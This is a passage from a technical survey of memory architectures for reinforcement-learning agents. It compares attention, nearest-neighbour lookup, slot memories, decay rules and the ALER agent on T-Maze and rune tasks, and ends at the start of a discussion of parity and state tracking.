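The right record can still determine the result with a weight of 0.13. If it has a value of +1 or −1 and the others have independent random values of +1 or −1, the others mostly cancel out. Their total contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the sign of the result is nearly always correct. The result becomes unreliable when the other records resemble each other. If all 999 have the same value, and that value changes from one episode to the next, they contribute +0.87 or −0.87 and outweigh the right record. Long stretches of near-identical observations, as in a corridor,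 are common in an agent's history.

The most direct remedy is to sharpen the scores with a larger β or with longer queries and keys. Doubling all the scores turns a lead of 5 into 10, which gives a weight of 0.96 among 1,000 records. With cosine similarity, the β required depends on how similar the records are. If the right record has similarity 1 and the others have 0, a weight of 0.9 among 1,000 records requires β = 9.1. If the others have similarity 0.9, it requires β = 91.

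If a wrong record has the highest score, doubling all the scores gives it even more weight. Larger gaps between scores also weaken the learning signal, as with unscaled dot products in a transformer. A small change in a record's score changes its weight w by w(1 − w) times as much, a factor of 0.25 when w is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when w is 0.001. So if a read early in training puts nearly all its weight on the wrong record, the right one gets almost no gradient to raise its score.

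### Reading only the nearest records

Another remedy is to keep the k best matches and ignore the rest. With k = 10, a lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.94 whether the memory has 10 records or a million. But if the right record isn't among the ten, it gets no weight and no gradient, so that read can't teach the network to rank it higher. Finding the best matches also requires comparing the query with every record, unless the memory has a search index.

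*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) used nearest-neighbor lookup at a large scale, with up to 500,000 records for each action. The agent uses this memory to estimate returns, rather than to remember something like a road sign. A convolutional network turns the current Atari screen into a query h. Each record contains a key hᵢ from an earlier screen and an estimate of the return that followed the action. For each action, the agent finds the records with keys closest to h and averages their estimates. It usually takes the action with the highest average. The records persist from one episode to the next. The agent can store a new estimate immediately, while gradient descent changes the convolutional network slowly.

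The weight of a record is proportional to 1/(‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001), where ‖h − hᵢ‖ is the distance between the query h and the record's key hᵢ. Pritzel and colleagues preferred this to a Gaussian because a Gaussian puts nearly all the weight on the closest record when every record is far away. For two records at distances of 3 and 4, the Gaussian exp(−distance²) gives the closer one a weight of 0.999, while the formula above gives it 0.64. Some averaging is desirable when estimating returns, because a single old estimate may be wrong.

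Because the score falls slowly with distance, a close match would get little weight in an average over the whole memory, so the agent uses only the 50 nearest records. An exact match scores 1/0.001 = 1,000. If every other record is at distance 1, and so scores about 1, the exact match gets a weight of 0.95 among 50 records but only 0.002 among 500,000. To avoid comparing the query with every key, the agent searches a kd-tree, an index that divides the space of keys into regions. The search is approximate, so it can miss a neighbor.

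After 10 million frames on 57 Atari games, Neural Episodic Control had a median human-normalized score of 54.6%. DQN with prioritised replay, the best agent without an episodic memory, scored 22.4%. At 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, DQN with prioritised replay was ahead by 89.0% to 83.3% in median score and by 332% to 145% in mean score. The memory made early learning faster but didn't lead to better final play. Part of the early advantage was unrelated to lookup, because the competing algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which hides the difference between small and large rewards, and Neural Episodic Control does not.

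Like Neural Episodic Control, the older episodic agent MFEC averages over similar past screens. When the two were compared, MFEC's keys were fixed random projections of the pixels, while Neural Episodic Control trained its keys on the rewards. MFEC's median was 45.4% at 10 million frames and 61.9% at 40 million. According to Pritzel and colleagues, the gap between the two agents was especially large in games where a few pixels determine the value of each action, because random projections can't single out those pixels.

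### Choosing a single slot

The extreme case is to read exactly one slot, as a conventional computer does. This removes dilution, but training the choice of slot requires something other than ordinary gradients, as it does for hard attention over an image. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016), which gives each slot a learnable address alongside its content, reports that discrete addressing did better than continuous addressing with a GRU controller. Its tasks were supervised, such as question answering, and provided much richer feedback than a reward at the end of an episode.

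A compromise is Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and divides by a low temperature τ:

w = softmax((ℓ + noise) / τ)

Here ℓ stands for the scores, and the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. At τ = 0.1, a slot whose noisy score leads the other nine by 0.5 has an effective lead of 5, which gives it a weight of 0.94. Gradients can still pass through the weights because they never become exactly 0 or 1. The gradients are uneven, however, because the factor w(1 − w) is now divided by τ. The result is 2.5 when a slot has half the weight and 0.01 when it has 0.999, so most of the learning signal comes from cases where the highest noisy scores are close.

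*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives an LSTM agent a 10-slot memory with this kind of read. A learned gate mixes the result with the LSTM's state and passes the mixture to the policy. The agent's success rate was at least 0.99 on five versions of a T-Maze in which symbols along the corridor can change the meaning of the first cue.

Precise reads probably don't explain this success. When Gumbel noise is added to the scores, the probability that a slot wins, meaning it has the highest noisy score, equals its softmax weight at a temperature of 1. ALER's read scores are cosine similarities, so the best slot can lead by at most 2. If it scores 1 and the other nine slots score −1, it wins only 45% of the time. If the others score 0, it wins 23% of the time. Lowering τ concentrates each read on the winning slot but doesn't change each slot's chance of winning. The agent draws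 new noise at every step, in testing as well as training, so it must have some way to cope with misses, such as storing the cue in several slots or also keeping it in the LSTM.

Shchendrigin and colleagues' tests on trained agents fit this account. In the most complicated of the five versions, a simple classifier recovered the initial cue with an accuracy of 0.98 from the LSTM's state and 0.85 from the slots. Removing the memory read lowered the success rate by 0.17 to 0.28 on three tasks, so the agent did use it. When the policy received only the memory read, the success rate was at most 0.26. That figure probably understates the read's value, because the policy had learned to act on a mixture and had no chance to adapt.

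### Hierarchical chunk attention

A hierarchy searches in two stages. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, divide the past into chunks of equal length and summarize each chunk by the average of its stored vectors. Their Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM) first compares a query with all the summaries and gives each chunk a relevance Rᵢ by softmax. It then picks the k most relevant chunks, applies ordinary multi-head attention inside each of them, and adds up the results, weighted by relevance:

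output = Σ Rᵢ · Attention(query, chunk i), summed over the k chosen chunks

With 1,024 records and a lead of 5, a flat search gives the right record a weight of 0.13. With 32 chunks of 32 records and a lead of 5 at both stages, the right chunk gets 0.83 and the right record gets 0.83 within it, so the record's overall weight is 0.68. HCAM also makes fewer comparisons. With N chunks of C steps, it makes about N + kC instead of NC, or 64 instead of 1,024 in this example if k = 1.

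HCAM's weak point is the summary, which averages the 32 records in a chunk. If only one record matches the query, and summaries are scored the same way as records, averaging shrinks that record's score lead from 5 to 0.16. The right chunk then gets a weight of 0.04, barely more than an equal share. HCAM has a separate query map for summaries, which training can make more sensitive, but the design still suits events that fill much of a chunk better than brief ones.

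In the ballet task, the agent stands in a room where up to eight dancers perform one after another. Each dance takes 16 steps, and no single step identifies it. A pause of 16 or 48 steps separates the dances. The agent then has to go to the dancer who performed a particular dance, such as a circle. In the object permanence task, three objects jump out of three identical boxes in turn, with delays of up to 30 seconds. After the lids close, the agent has to look away and then go to the box with a named object. In the word-learning task, the agent learns the names of three new objects, carries out distractor tasks, and then has to find one of the three by name.

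Lampinen and colleagues compared HCAM with an LSTM and with a gated version of Transformer-XL, a transformer that attends over a fixed window of cached activations. All the agents had the same kinds of input networks and learned to reconstruct their observations as an auxiliary task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of correct final choices across three training runs.

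| Task | HCAM | Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballet, 2 dances, short pauses | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 1.4 | 97.4 ± 1.8 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, short pauses | 98.1 ± 3.3 | 65.7 ± 13.7 | 25.2 ± 2.7 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, long pauses | 97.2 ± 2.5 | 49.2 ± 13.0 | 29.7 ± 9.4 |
| Objects, no delay | 96.7 ± 0.9 | 82.2 ± 28.7 | 33.2 ± 6.6 |
| Objects, 30-second delays | 91.7 ± 8.3 | 46.1 ± 20.0 | 34.8 ± 5.5 |
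| Words, 10 distractor tasks | 93.0 ± 4.0 | 76.7 ± 12.5 | 21.0 ± 18.3 |
| Words from 4 episodes earlier | 82.8 ± 6.4 | 49.3 ± 16.5 | 19.8 ± 17.4 |

Random guessing would score 12.5% with eight dancers and 33% with three boxes. The two word-learning rows test generalization, because during training the agents faced at most two distractor tasks and never had to recall a word from an earlier episode.

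The ballet with eight dances and short pauses is the most informative comparison because the whole performance fits inside Transformer-XL's window. Even with every record available, the agent chose the wrong dancer about a third of the time. With long pauses, the performance takes about 460 steps but the window covers only 256, so lost records may explain part of the further drop in accuracy.

Control experiments help explain HCAM's advantage. A Transformer-XL twice as wide or twice as deep still did worse than HCAM on word learning. Limiting Transformer-XL to its 16 best-matching individual steps left its ballet scores about the same, and it failed to learn the word-learning task properly even with 32. Top-k selection alone is therefore not enough. One likely reason is that a chunk brings in a run of neighboring steps, so a rough match can retrieve a complete dance, whereas individual steps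 must each be matched correctly. The chunks didn't need to line up with the dances, and HCAM also did well with other chunk sizes. With k = 1, HCAM still learned the ballet tasks fairly well, but it struggled with the long object tasks unless k was at least 4. These tests of k used one run per setting.

HCAM also did well on tasks that other researchers had designed for their own memory systems. It scored 97.0% on remembering a color from the start of an episode and 97.5% on chaining facts from several stored pairs, about as well as the specialized systems. On a navigation task built from Google Street View images, it earned an average reward of 26.8, compared with 19.9 for Transformer-XL. A specialized planning network did about as well and learned faster.

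To see whether the agent retrieved the right chunk, Lampinen and colleagues examined 93 successful runs in which the last question was about a word from the first of four episodes. In all four layers, the agent gave more weight to the first learning phase when the question was about a word from that phase than when it was about a later word. This is evidence that the search responds to the query rather than favoring old or recent chunks. A configuration error complicates the analysis, because it gave HCAM a longer window of ordinary attention than intended in most of the supplementary experiments, including this one. The table shows the corrected results, in which HCAM generalized somewhat less well on word learning but still did much better than the other agents.

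The two-stage search also makes training harder. Choosing the top k chunks is not differentiable, and HCAM blocks all gradients into the stored past, as Transformer-XL does for records from before the current training window. Training on an error at the end of an episode can therefore improve the query, but it can't change how the agent encoded the dance hundreds of steps earlier. The reconstruction task compensates by training the agent to encode its observations in detail. Without it, HCAM did not perform substantially above chance on the ballet tasks.

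HCAM ran about 30–40% faster than the gated Transformer-XL, but it saves only computation, not storage. The agent has to keep every step because any chunk might turn out to be relevant. Lampinen and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of thousands of steps on the hardware of the time.

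## Writing, overwriting and forgetting

In the classic T-Maze, the agent only has to remember the message on the road sign until it reaches the junction. Two small changes make the maze harder. If a second sign halfway along the corridor gives a new goal, the agent has to discard the first message. If the corridor instead contains a marker that means "turn the other way", the agent has to reverse the first message, so it must still remember it.

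In their October 2026 paper on the ALER agent, Shchendrigin and colleagues define these requirements through the target y, the turn that would be correct if the agent had to decide now. Each observation updates the target by yₜ = F(yₜ₋₁), where F depends on the observation. The observation requires retention if F leaves every target unchanged, rewriting if F gives the same result for every old target, and experience fusion in all other cases. With two possible turns, F can only be "keep", "always left", "always right" or "swap", and only "swap" requires fusion.

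These definitions specify the task but not how the agent stores information. In an online solution, the agent updates the stored target as soon as a marker appears. In a deferred solution, it keeps the original sign and a separate record of the markers, and works out the answer later. Which solution is easier depends on the agent's rule for writing to memory.

### Adding, erasing and gating

Each step adds a key and a value to a transformer's cache, and no later step changes them. An outdated sign stays in the cache until it leaves the window, so the read has to favor the newest sign. If ten signs match the query equally well, each gets a tenth of the weight, but the position codes can break the tie. If they lower a record's score by 0.3 for every step of age and the signs are 10 steps apart, the newest gets 95% of the weight that goes to signs. If the signs are 2 steps apart, the newest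 gets only 45%, and the older signs together can have more influence on the result. A steeper penalty would help, but it would also favor recent corridor squares over the sign.

The Neural Turing Machine changes its slots in place. Its write head computes a weight w(i) for each slot, an erase vector e with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. The new content is

Mₜ(i) = (1 − w(i) e) ⊙ Mₜ₋₁(i) + w(i) a

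Graves and colleagues modeled the erase and add steps on the LSTM's forget and input gates. Suppose a slot contains +1 for north and the agent wants to store −1 for south. If the write weight and erase value are both 1, the slot changes to −1. If the weight is only 0.5 and the erase value is still 1, the slot ends up at 0, which indicates neither direction. The same happens if the head adds −1 at full weight without erasing. With several write heads, all erasures come before any additions, as *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* specifies, so no head can erase what another has just added.

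When a new sign appears, an LSTM can replace the old one by closing its forget gate and opening its input gate. Fusion requires more than gating, because a gate between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored number but can't switch it between positive and negative. To turn +1 into −1, the network has to use its own previous output when it computes the new content. An LSTM can do this because its output feeds back into the next step, and a Neural Turing Machine can do it by reading a slot before it writes.

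### Fixed decay

Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, replaced the forget gate with steady fading. The memory S (for which FFM is the usual abbreviation) is a matrix of complex numbers that changes by

Sₙ = γ ⊙ Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ  with  γ = exp(−α − iω)

where xₙ is the new input, copied across the columns. The decay rate α determines how fast an entry fades, and ω makes it oscillate, so that its phase shows how long ago it arrived. A gate controls how much of each input enters. Training adjusts α and ω, but they don't depend on what the agent observes.

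Morad and colleagues tested the design on POPGym, a large suite of partially observable tasks, where it achieved a mean score of 0.399. Without decay the score fell to 0.333, below that of a GRU. With decay rates fixed at their initial values it was 0.390, so the benefit came mostly from having some decay and only slightly from learning the rates. Learned rates can still fit a task closely. When the agent had to repeat the observation from 32 steps earlier, the learned rates in the part that chooses actions kept inputs in memory for about 32 steps. The fixed rule also allows parallel processing of all steps of an episode, which made training nearly a hundred times faster than with a GRU.

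Fading removes an old sign only gradually. Suppose the memory keeps 80% of its content per step and adds up signs worth +1 or −1. If signs are 10 steps apart, each has 11% of the strength of the next, so the newest determines whether the sum is positive or negative. If they are 2 steps apart, the ratio is 64%, and three older signs together have 1.3 times the strength of the newest, so they can outweigh it. For the newest sign to always determine the result, each sign must have at most half the strength of the one after it.

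*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) finds a similar threshold in its theory of fading memories. If the memory keeps less than half of its content per step, different histories are guaranteed to leave distinguishable traces, but by the paper's bounds, learning from the trace is no more efficient than learning from a window of recent observations. Slower fading removes that guarantee, but traces can then be much more efficient than windows if most differences between histories don't matter. The paper proves this using a T-Maze.

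### Learned calibration

In the design of Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, the current input determines how much each entry fades or grows. The memory (SHM) is a matrix M that changes by

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ⊙ Cₜ + Uₜ  with  Cₜ = 1 + tanh(θₜ ⊗ v(xₜ))

Here Uₜ is new content, v is a learned linear map, and ⊗ is the outer product. Every entry of the calibration matrix Cₜ lies between 0 and 2, so an input can erase, keep or strengthen a memory entry. Other write rules have the same form. If every entry of C is 1, the rule only adds to the memory, and if C is constant, the memory fades or grows at a fixed rate.

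Le and colleagues object to a constant C because its effect compounds. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks an entry to 0.00003 of its original value, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. They instead draw θₜ at random from 128 learned vectors at each step, which weakens the correlation between successive factors. If the inputs follow a zero-mean Gaussian distribution and the factors are independent across steps, the expected product of the factors is 1.

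However, an expected product of 1 does not keep a typical entry near 1. If each factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the expected product is also 1, but the product of 50 of each is less than a millionth. Le and colleagues acknowledge that stability isn't guaranteed. In their measurements, the shrinking entries faded more slowly than with the other learned calibration rules, and training worked better.

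SHM did well on long retention tasks. In one of them, the agent sees a color, picks apples for 250 or 500 steps and then has to find the door of that color. SHM solved both versions, while FFM succeeded 77% of the time with 250 steps and 25% with 500. On twelve of POPGym's hardest memory tasks, where returns run from −100 to 100, SHM averaged −5, FFM −24 and a GRU −28. The GRU still scored highest on the easiest task that required repeating earlier observations, with 99.9 against SHM's 88.9.

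Neither SHM nor FFM can flip the sign of a stored +1 or −1 in place. That would require multiplying the entry by −1 when a marker appears, but SHM's factors are never negative and FFM's don't depend on the input. The new content can't compensate, because it doesn't depend on what is in memory. Both designs therefore have to store the sign and the marker separately, and later layers have to combine them.

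### Writing as an action

With all these rules, the agent learns what to write by gradient descent through the memory. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) instead makes writing one of the agent's choices. At each step, the agent picks an action in the environment and an action on an external memory, and the memory's contents become part of the agent's next observation. Any standard algorithm for memory-free agents can then train the agent.

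The simplest such memory is a string of k bits that the agent can set freely. In one test, a force pulls the agent down and away from a cookie until it presses a button, and the agent can't observe whether the force is on. One bit is enough to record whether it is on, but the agents didn't learn to use the bit reliably. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute this to the agent's freedom to write anything to memory. An agent that records "force off" without pressing the button moves to a memory state in which it usually gets the cookie soon, so the false record looks valuable. With k bits, there are also 2ᵏ possible writes at each step.

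They proposed a buffer of k observations, in which the agent chooses whether to replace the oldest observation with the current one. The agent can no longer record an event that never happened, but its memory can still be misleading. In another test, the agent must press three buttons in order without seeing anything, and it can store its last press. A memory of button 2 normally means that it has pressed 1 and then 2, but pressing 2 first leads to the same memory. Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action from the estimated value of the next step, kept switching between a perfect policy and one that earned nothing. Estimating values from rewards over many steps reduces such errors, as do larger buffers.

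With PPO, buffers of six observations solved two hallway navigation tasks on which an LSTM did no better than random actions. On two grid-world memory tasks, buffers of three worked in all 30 runs, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. A buffer suits rewriting because one slot is enough if the agent stores each new sign and skips the corridor. For fusion, the buffer must hold both the sign and the markers, whereas an agent with free bits could flip one.

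The agent still has to discover which observations to store. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, gave a similar agent an extra reward for keeping rare observations:

R(m) = β [Σ (1 − P(o)) − c]

The sum runs over the observations in the memory, P(o) is how often each occurs, c is the capacity and β sets the size of the reward. In a maze that shows the required turns only in the first two steps, the agent earned 9.86, where reaching the goal is worth 10 points, and it replaced the first instruction in memory once it had taken that turn. It learned slowly without the extra reward. But rewarding rarity works poorly in noisy environments. In Bakker's T-Maze with random digits, nearly every corridor observation is unique, so the agent would be rewarded as much for storing noise as for storing the road sign.

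### The Endless T-Maze

Shchendrigin and colleagues tested rewriting directly in their January 2026 study. In their Endless T-Maze, the agent goes through up to ten corridors and sees a new left or right cue for one step at the start of each. It also observes its relative position in the corridor. It receives 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong one and −0.01 for any other step. An episode is a success only if the agent gets through every corridor, so guessing succeeds with probability 0.5 for one corridor, 0.125 for three, 0.03 for five and 0.001 for ten.

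The table gives mean success rates for agents that were all trained with PPO. It includes ALER, which the same group later tested on these tasks. The gated transformer is GTrXL, which is adapted for reinforcement learning.

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | Gated transformer | Memory-free | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of length 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 of length 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
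| 1 of length 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 of length 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 5 of length 10 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 10 of length 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 3 of random length up to 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 of random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

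The LSTM handled both fixed and random corridor lengths. FFM did well with fixed lengths but failed with several corridors of random length, as expected if a fixed rate of fading can't suit both short and long gaps. But FFM scored 0.00 with three corridors of random length, where guessing would give 0.125, so confusing old and new cues can't be the whole problem.

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its learnable forget gate. To test this, they compared the LSTM with a GRU and a simple recurrent network without gates, using fixed corridors of length 5 and 10. The simple network succeeded in only a few of the settings. The GRU generalized to different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, to different lengths, while the LSTM generalized best to different lengths. Gates clearly helped, but they also make it easier to learn across long gaps, so the comparison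 doesn't show that forgetting was the reason. The explanation also doesn't fit SHM well. Shchendrigin and colleagues describe SHM as lacking an explicit forgetting mechanism, but its calibration matrix can set memory entries to zero, and Le and colleagues observed it doing so.

Differences in training complicate the ranking further. Each agent trained for two million steps, but the LSTM updated its policy after every 2,048 steps, the transformer after every 16,384, and FFM and SHM after every 65,536, so the LSTM had about 980 rounds of updates, the transformer 120, and the other two 30 each. The LSTM's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions to encourage exploration, was also 100 times as large as the others'.

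The group's other test, Color-Cubes, takes place on a grid. In each phase, the agent has to reach the cube of a given color. It sees the colors only at the start of a phase and when a cube has jumped to a new place. In the Medium version, the update after a jump shows all positions and colors, so the agent can replace its old map. But in the Extreme version, the update shows only positions, so the agent has to work out which cube moved by comparing them with its old map, which is called experience fusion.

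With three cubes on a 5 × 5 grid, every agent scored zero on both versions, so these scores can't be used to compare them. The zeros also don't show that memory was the obstacle, because the experiment included no agent that could see the colors throughout. On the Trivial version, with one cube and no rewriting, FFM, SHM and the gated transformer scored 1.00, while the LSTM reached only 0.52.

### ALER: an LSTM with rewritable slots

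At each step, ALER's LSTM processes the observation and produces a state h. The agent uses h to compute a Gumbel-Softmax read weight wᵢ for each of its ten slots mᵢ. With V, G and W as learned matrices and b and b′ as learned vectors, the rest of the step is

read: r = Σᵢ wᵢ V mᵢ

gate: g = σ(G[h, r] + b)  and  z = g ⊙ r + (1 − g) ⊙ h

write: x = W h + b′  and  mᵢ ← (1 − uᵢ) mᵢ + uᵢ x

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The policy and the value estimate both use the mixture z. The write has its own Gumbel-Softmax weights uᵢ, so the agent can read one slot and overwrite another in the same step. The write follows the erase-and-add rule with a full erase, so a weight near 1 replaces a slot almost completely.

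The write weights always sum to one, so the agent can't skip a write. A slot keeps its content only if later writes go to other slots. If the agent chose slots at random, the probability that a given slot kept its content would be 0.35 after ten writes and 0.005 after 50. The result of a read never returns to the LSTM or the slots. The gate can therefore combine an old cue with a recent marker for the current decision, but only the LSTM can store such a combination.

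In the Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues report a success rate of 1.00 for ALER in 15 of 16 settings and 0.82 in the other. S5, a recurrent model with a linear update, scored 1.00 in 14 settings and 0.80 in the other two. The Differentiable Neural Computer solved only the single corridors of fixed length. These three agents trained for six million steps, while the scores for the other agents came from the January study.

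After training on ten corridors of length 10, ALER still scored 1.00 at length 30. The LSTM agent's score fell below 0.5 at length 20 and to zero at length 30.

### How much memory a task requires

Suppose the agent's memory can have M different values at the junction, all K targets are equally likely, and the junction itself gives no hint. Each memory value can lead to the correct choice for only one target, so

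success rate ≤ min(1, M/K)

A memory-free agent has M = 1, so its success rate can't exceed 1/K. With eight branches, perfect success requires at least eight memory values, or three bits.

Shchendrigin and colleagues also count the states needed for tasks in which the target changes partway through. In their Rune T-Maze, the agent sees a left or right cue at the start of a corridor of length 10 and then crosses markers called runes. Invert swaps the target, and NoOp does nothing. SkipNext cancels the next rune, RepeatPrev repeats the last one that took effect, and ResetRules restores the original cue. Each rune in a task appears with probability 0.8, at a random position. A task with only Invert needs two states, one for each possible target. A task with ResetRules needs four, because the agent must also remember the original cue. The table shows mean success rates over five training runs.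 DNC stands for Differentiable Neural Computer.

| Runes | States | LSTM | FFM | SHM | Gated transformer | S5 | DNC | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NoOp, Invert | 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| SkipNext, Invert | 4 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Three Inverts, ResetRules | 4 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
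| RepeatPrev, SkipNext, Invert | 10 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Each score comes from the training checkpoint that did best on the same 100 test episodes, which favors lucky checkpoints. But ALER also scored 1.00 on 300 new episodes of the Invert task and of the task with RepeatPrev.

FFM and SHM did worse on the tasks that need four or more states, probably because they had trouble learning the rule. Capacity can't be the reason, since ten states take less than four bits and both memories contain thousands of numbers. The LSTM's scores on the first two tasks, 0.84 and 0.78, suggest that it had learned to remember the cue and always assume that it had crossed an Invert rune. An agent that does this is right 80% of the time.

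### Where ALER fails

In Rune Multi-Corridor, the junction has 4, 8 or 16 branches. With four branches, ALER scored 1.00 without runes and 0.83 with an Invert rune, while the LSTM scored 1.00 and 0.77. With eight or more branches, no architecture exceeded 0.35. ALER scored 0.00 with eight branches, with or without the rune, which is below the 0.125 expected from random guessing.

The rewards explain how an agent can do worse than guessing. If it never chooses a branch, the episode ends after 20 steps with a total penalty of 0.20. A random choice has an expected reward of 2/8 − 1 = −0.75 with eight branches and −0.875 with sixteen. Until the agent can use the cue, it gets a higher reward by not choosing, but then it gets no feedback that would teach it what the cue means. The M/K bound is no obstacle here, because an LSTM state of 256 numbers can easily represent three bits.

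Learning from images was difficult too. Shchendrigin and colleagues put the same runes into a grid-world maze and trained ALER and an LSTM for 30 million steps. ALER did better in eight of ten settings, but it averaged only 0.70, against the LSTM's 0.66. On the three harder rune combinations, ALER scored between 0.57 and 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. Each score is the best of about 300 checkpoints.

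### What the slots contribute

In the tests on trained agents mentioned earlier, Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced the learned gate with a constant. The long maze in the table has 20 corridors of length 50, far beyond the training range. Each figure is a mean over three training runs.

| Input to the policy | Long Endless T-Maze | Invert | RepeatPrev, SkipNext, Invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
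| LSTM state only | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Equal mixture | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Memory read only | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The policy uses the read, but the slots may not contain anything the LSTM has lost. In the Invert task, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the agent's internal activations) recovered the required turn from the LSTM state with perfect accuracy. The success rate with the LSTM state alone was still only 0.83, probably because the policy had no chance to adapt, as was also the case with the read alone.

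Other probes confirm that ALER can store a new cue in one write. In the long Endless T-Maze, the probes recovered the cue from the slots with an accuracy of 0.52 just before the write, which is about chance, and 0.99 just after it. Accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 along the corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues see this as evidence that the slots retain the cue. The LSTM could equally be rewriting the cue repeatedly, because the probes also recovered it from the write candidate x with an accuracy of 1.00 at every position tested. The choice of slot was almost unrelated to the cue or to the agent's position, which makes undisturbed storage for 50 steps less likely. The probes recovered the cue with an accuracy of only 0.60 from the vector that the agent retrieved at the junction.

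Shchendrigin and colleagues argue that ALER uses a deferred solution for the task with RepeatPrev, keeping the cue in the slots and the state of the runes in the LSTM. The probes support this only weakly. They recovered the cue more accurately from the LSTM state than from the slots. They predicted whether the target was inverted with an accuracy of 0.70 from the LSTM state and 0.59 from the slots, and whether a skip was pending with 0.64 and 0.47. The gate responded to runes, but its values changed by only 0.02 to 0.04 more than at comparable steps without a rune.

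The best evidence that the slots help is the gap between ALER and the LSTM agent on the Rune T-Maze, since both went through a hyperparameter search and trained for six million steps. The slots may help by making the solution easier to learn, even if the LSTM could represent it without them.

### Can attention rewrite?

In the January study, Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that attention-based and cache-based agents do poorly when a task requires rewriting, and they note that transformers have no explicit mechanism for selective forgetting. The gated transformer's score of 0.01 with ten corridors of random length seems to fit this conclusion, but rewriting can't explain why the same agent scored only 0.43 to 0.57 with a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite. Its cache covered 100 steps, so the cue was always available. The researchers suspect that the cause was unstable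 training with sparse rewards, since the transformer scored 1.00 on Trivial Color-Cubes, which gives feedback more often.

An architecture fails to represent a solution if no setting of its weights would solve the task, and fails to train if such a setting exists but learning doesn't find it. One successful run rules out a failure to represent on that task, but unsuccessful runs can't establish one.

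By this standard, the January results are already evidence that the transformer can rewrite. With ten corridors of length 5, it had to switch to a new cue nine times, and its mean success rate was 0.61 (standard error 0.17), compared with 0.001 for guessing. After training on three corridors of random length up to 5, it reached 0.38 on five corridors, where guessing would give 0.03.

The gated transformer did better in the October results. After a new hyperparameter search and three times as many training steps, it scored at least 0.99 on four of the five Rune T-Maze tasks and 0.92 on the other. A fifth of the episodes in the Invert task are ordinary T-Mazes with no rune, so the transformer can represent retention too. On the task with ResetRules, it had to disregard Invert runes still in its cache, which has the same effect on its decision as overwriting them.

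The LSTM scored 1.00 with SkipNext and Invert but 0.84 with Invert alone, although the first task includes every kind of episode found in the second. Its weakness on Invert alone must therefore also come from training.

These results rule out a general inability to rewrite, but the tasks were short. An episode of the Rune T-Maze has at most four runes in a corridor of length 10. The October paper reuses the transformer's January scores for the Endless T-Maze, so neither study shows whether better training would also raise its score of 0.01 on ten corridors of random length.

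## Looking up a record versus tracking a changing situation

An agent that crosses one Invert rune in the T-Maze can look up two records, the cue and the rune, and combine them. If the corridor held hundreds of runes, every one would affect the correct turn, so the agent would have to count them all or keep a running answer and reverse it at each rune. Keeping a running estimate of a hidden situation that changes step by step is called state tracking.

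### Parity

The simplest tracking task is parity. The agent sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to report whether the number of 1s is even or odd. A recurrent agent needs only one bit of memory, which it flips at every 1 and leaves unchanged at every 0. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the bit starts at even and then becomes odd, stays odd, becomes even and becomes odd again. The same rule works for strings of any length.

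An attention head outputs a weighted average. If it gives equal weight to n symbols with values 0 and 1, the average is the fraction of 1s, and changing one symbol changes it by 1/n. With 10 symbols, five 1s give 0.5 and six give 0.6. With 1,000 symbols, 500 and 501 give 0.500 and 0.501, and later layers have to turn that small difference into opposite answers about whether the count is even or odd. One function that can do this is cos(πna), where a is the average. It equals 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one, but its steepest slope is πn, which grows with the length of the string. Training on strings of up to 25 symbols doesn't require a network to learn the steeper slope needed for 50.

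Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Every symbol matters equally in parity, but the weights sum to one, so at most ten symbols can have a weight of 0.1 or more. A lookup depends on only one record, and sharper scores can keep that record's weight high in a large cache.

### The argument against transformers

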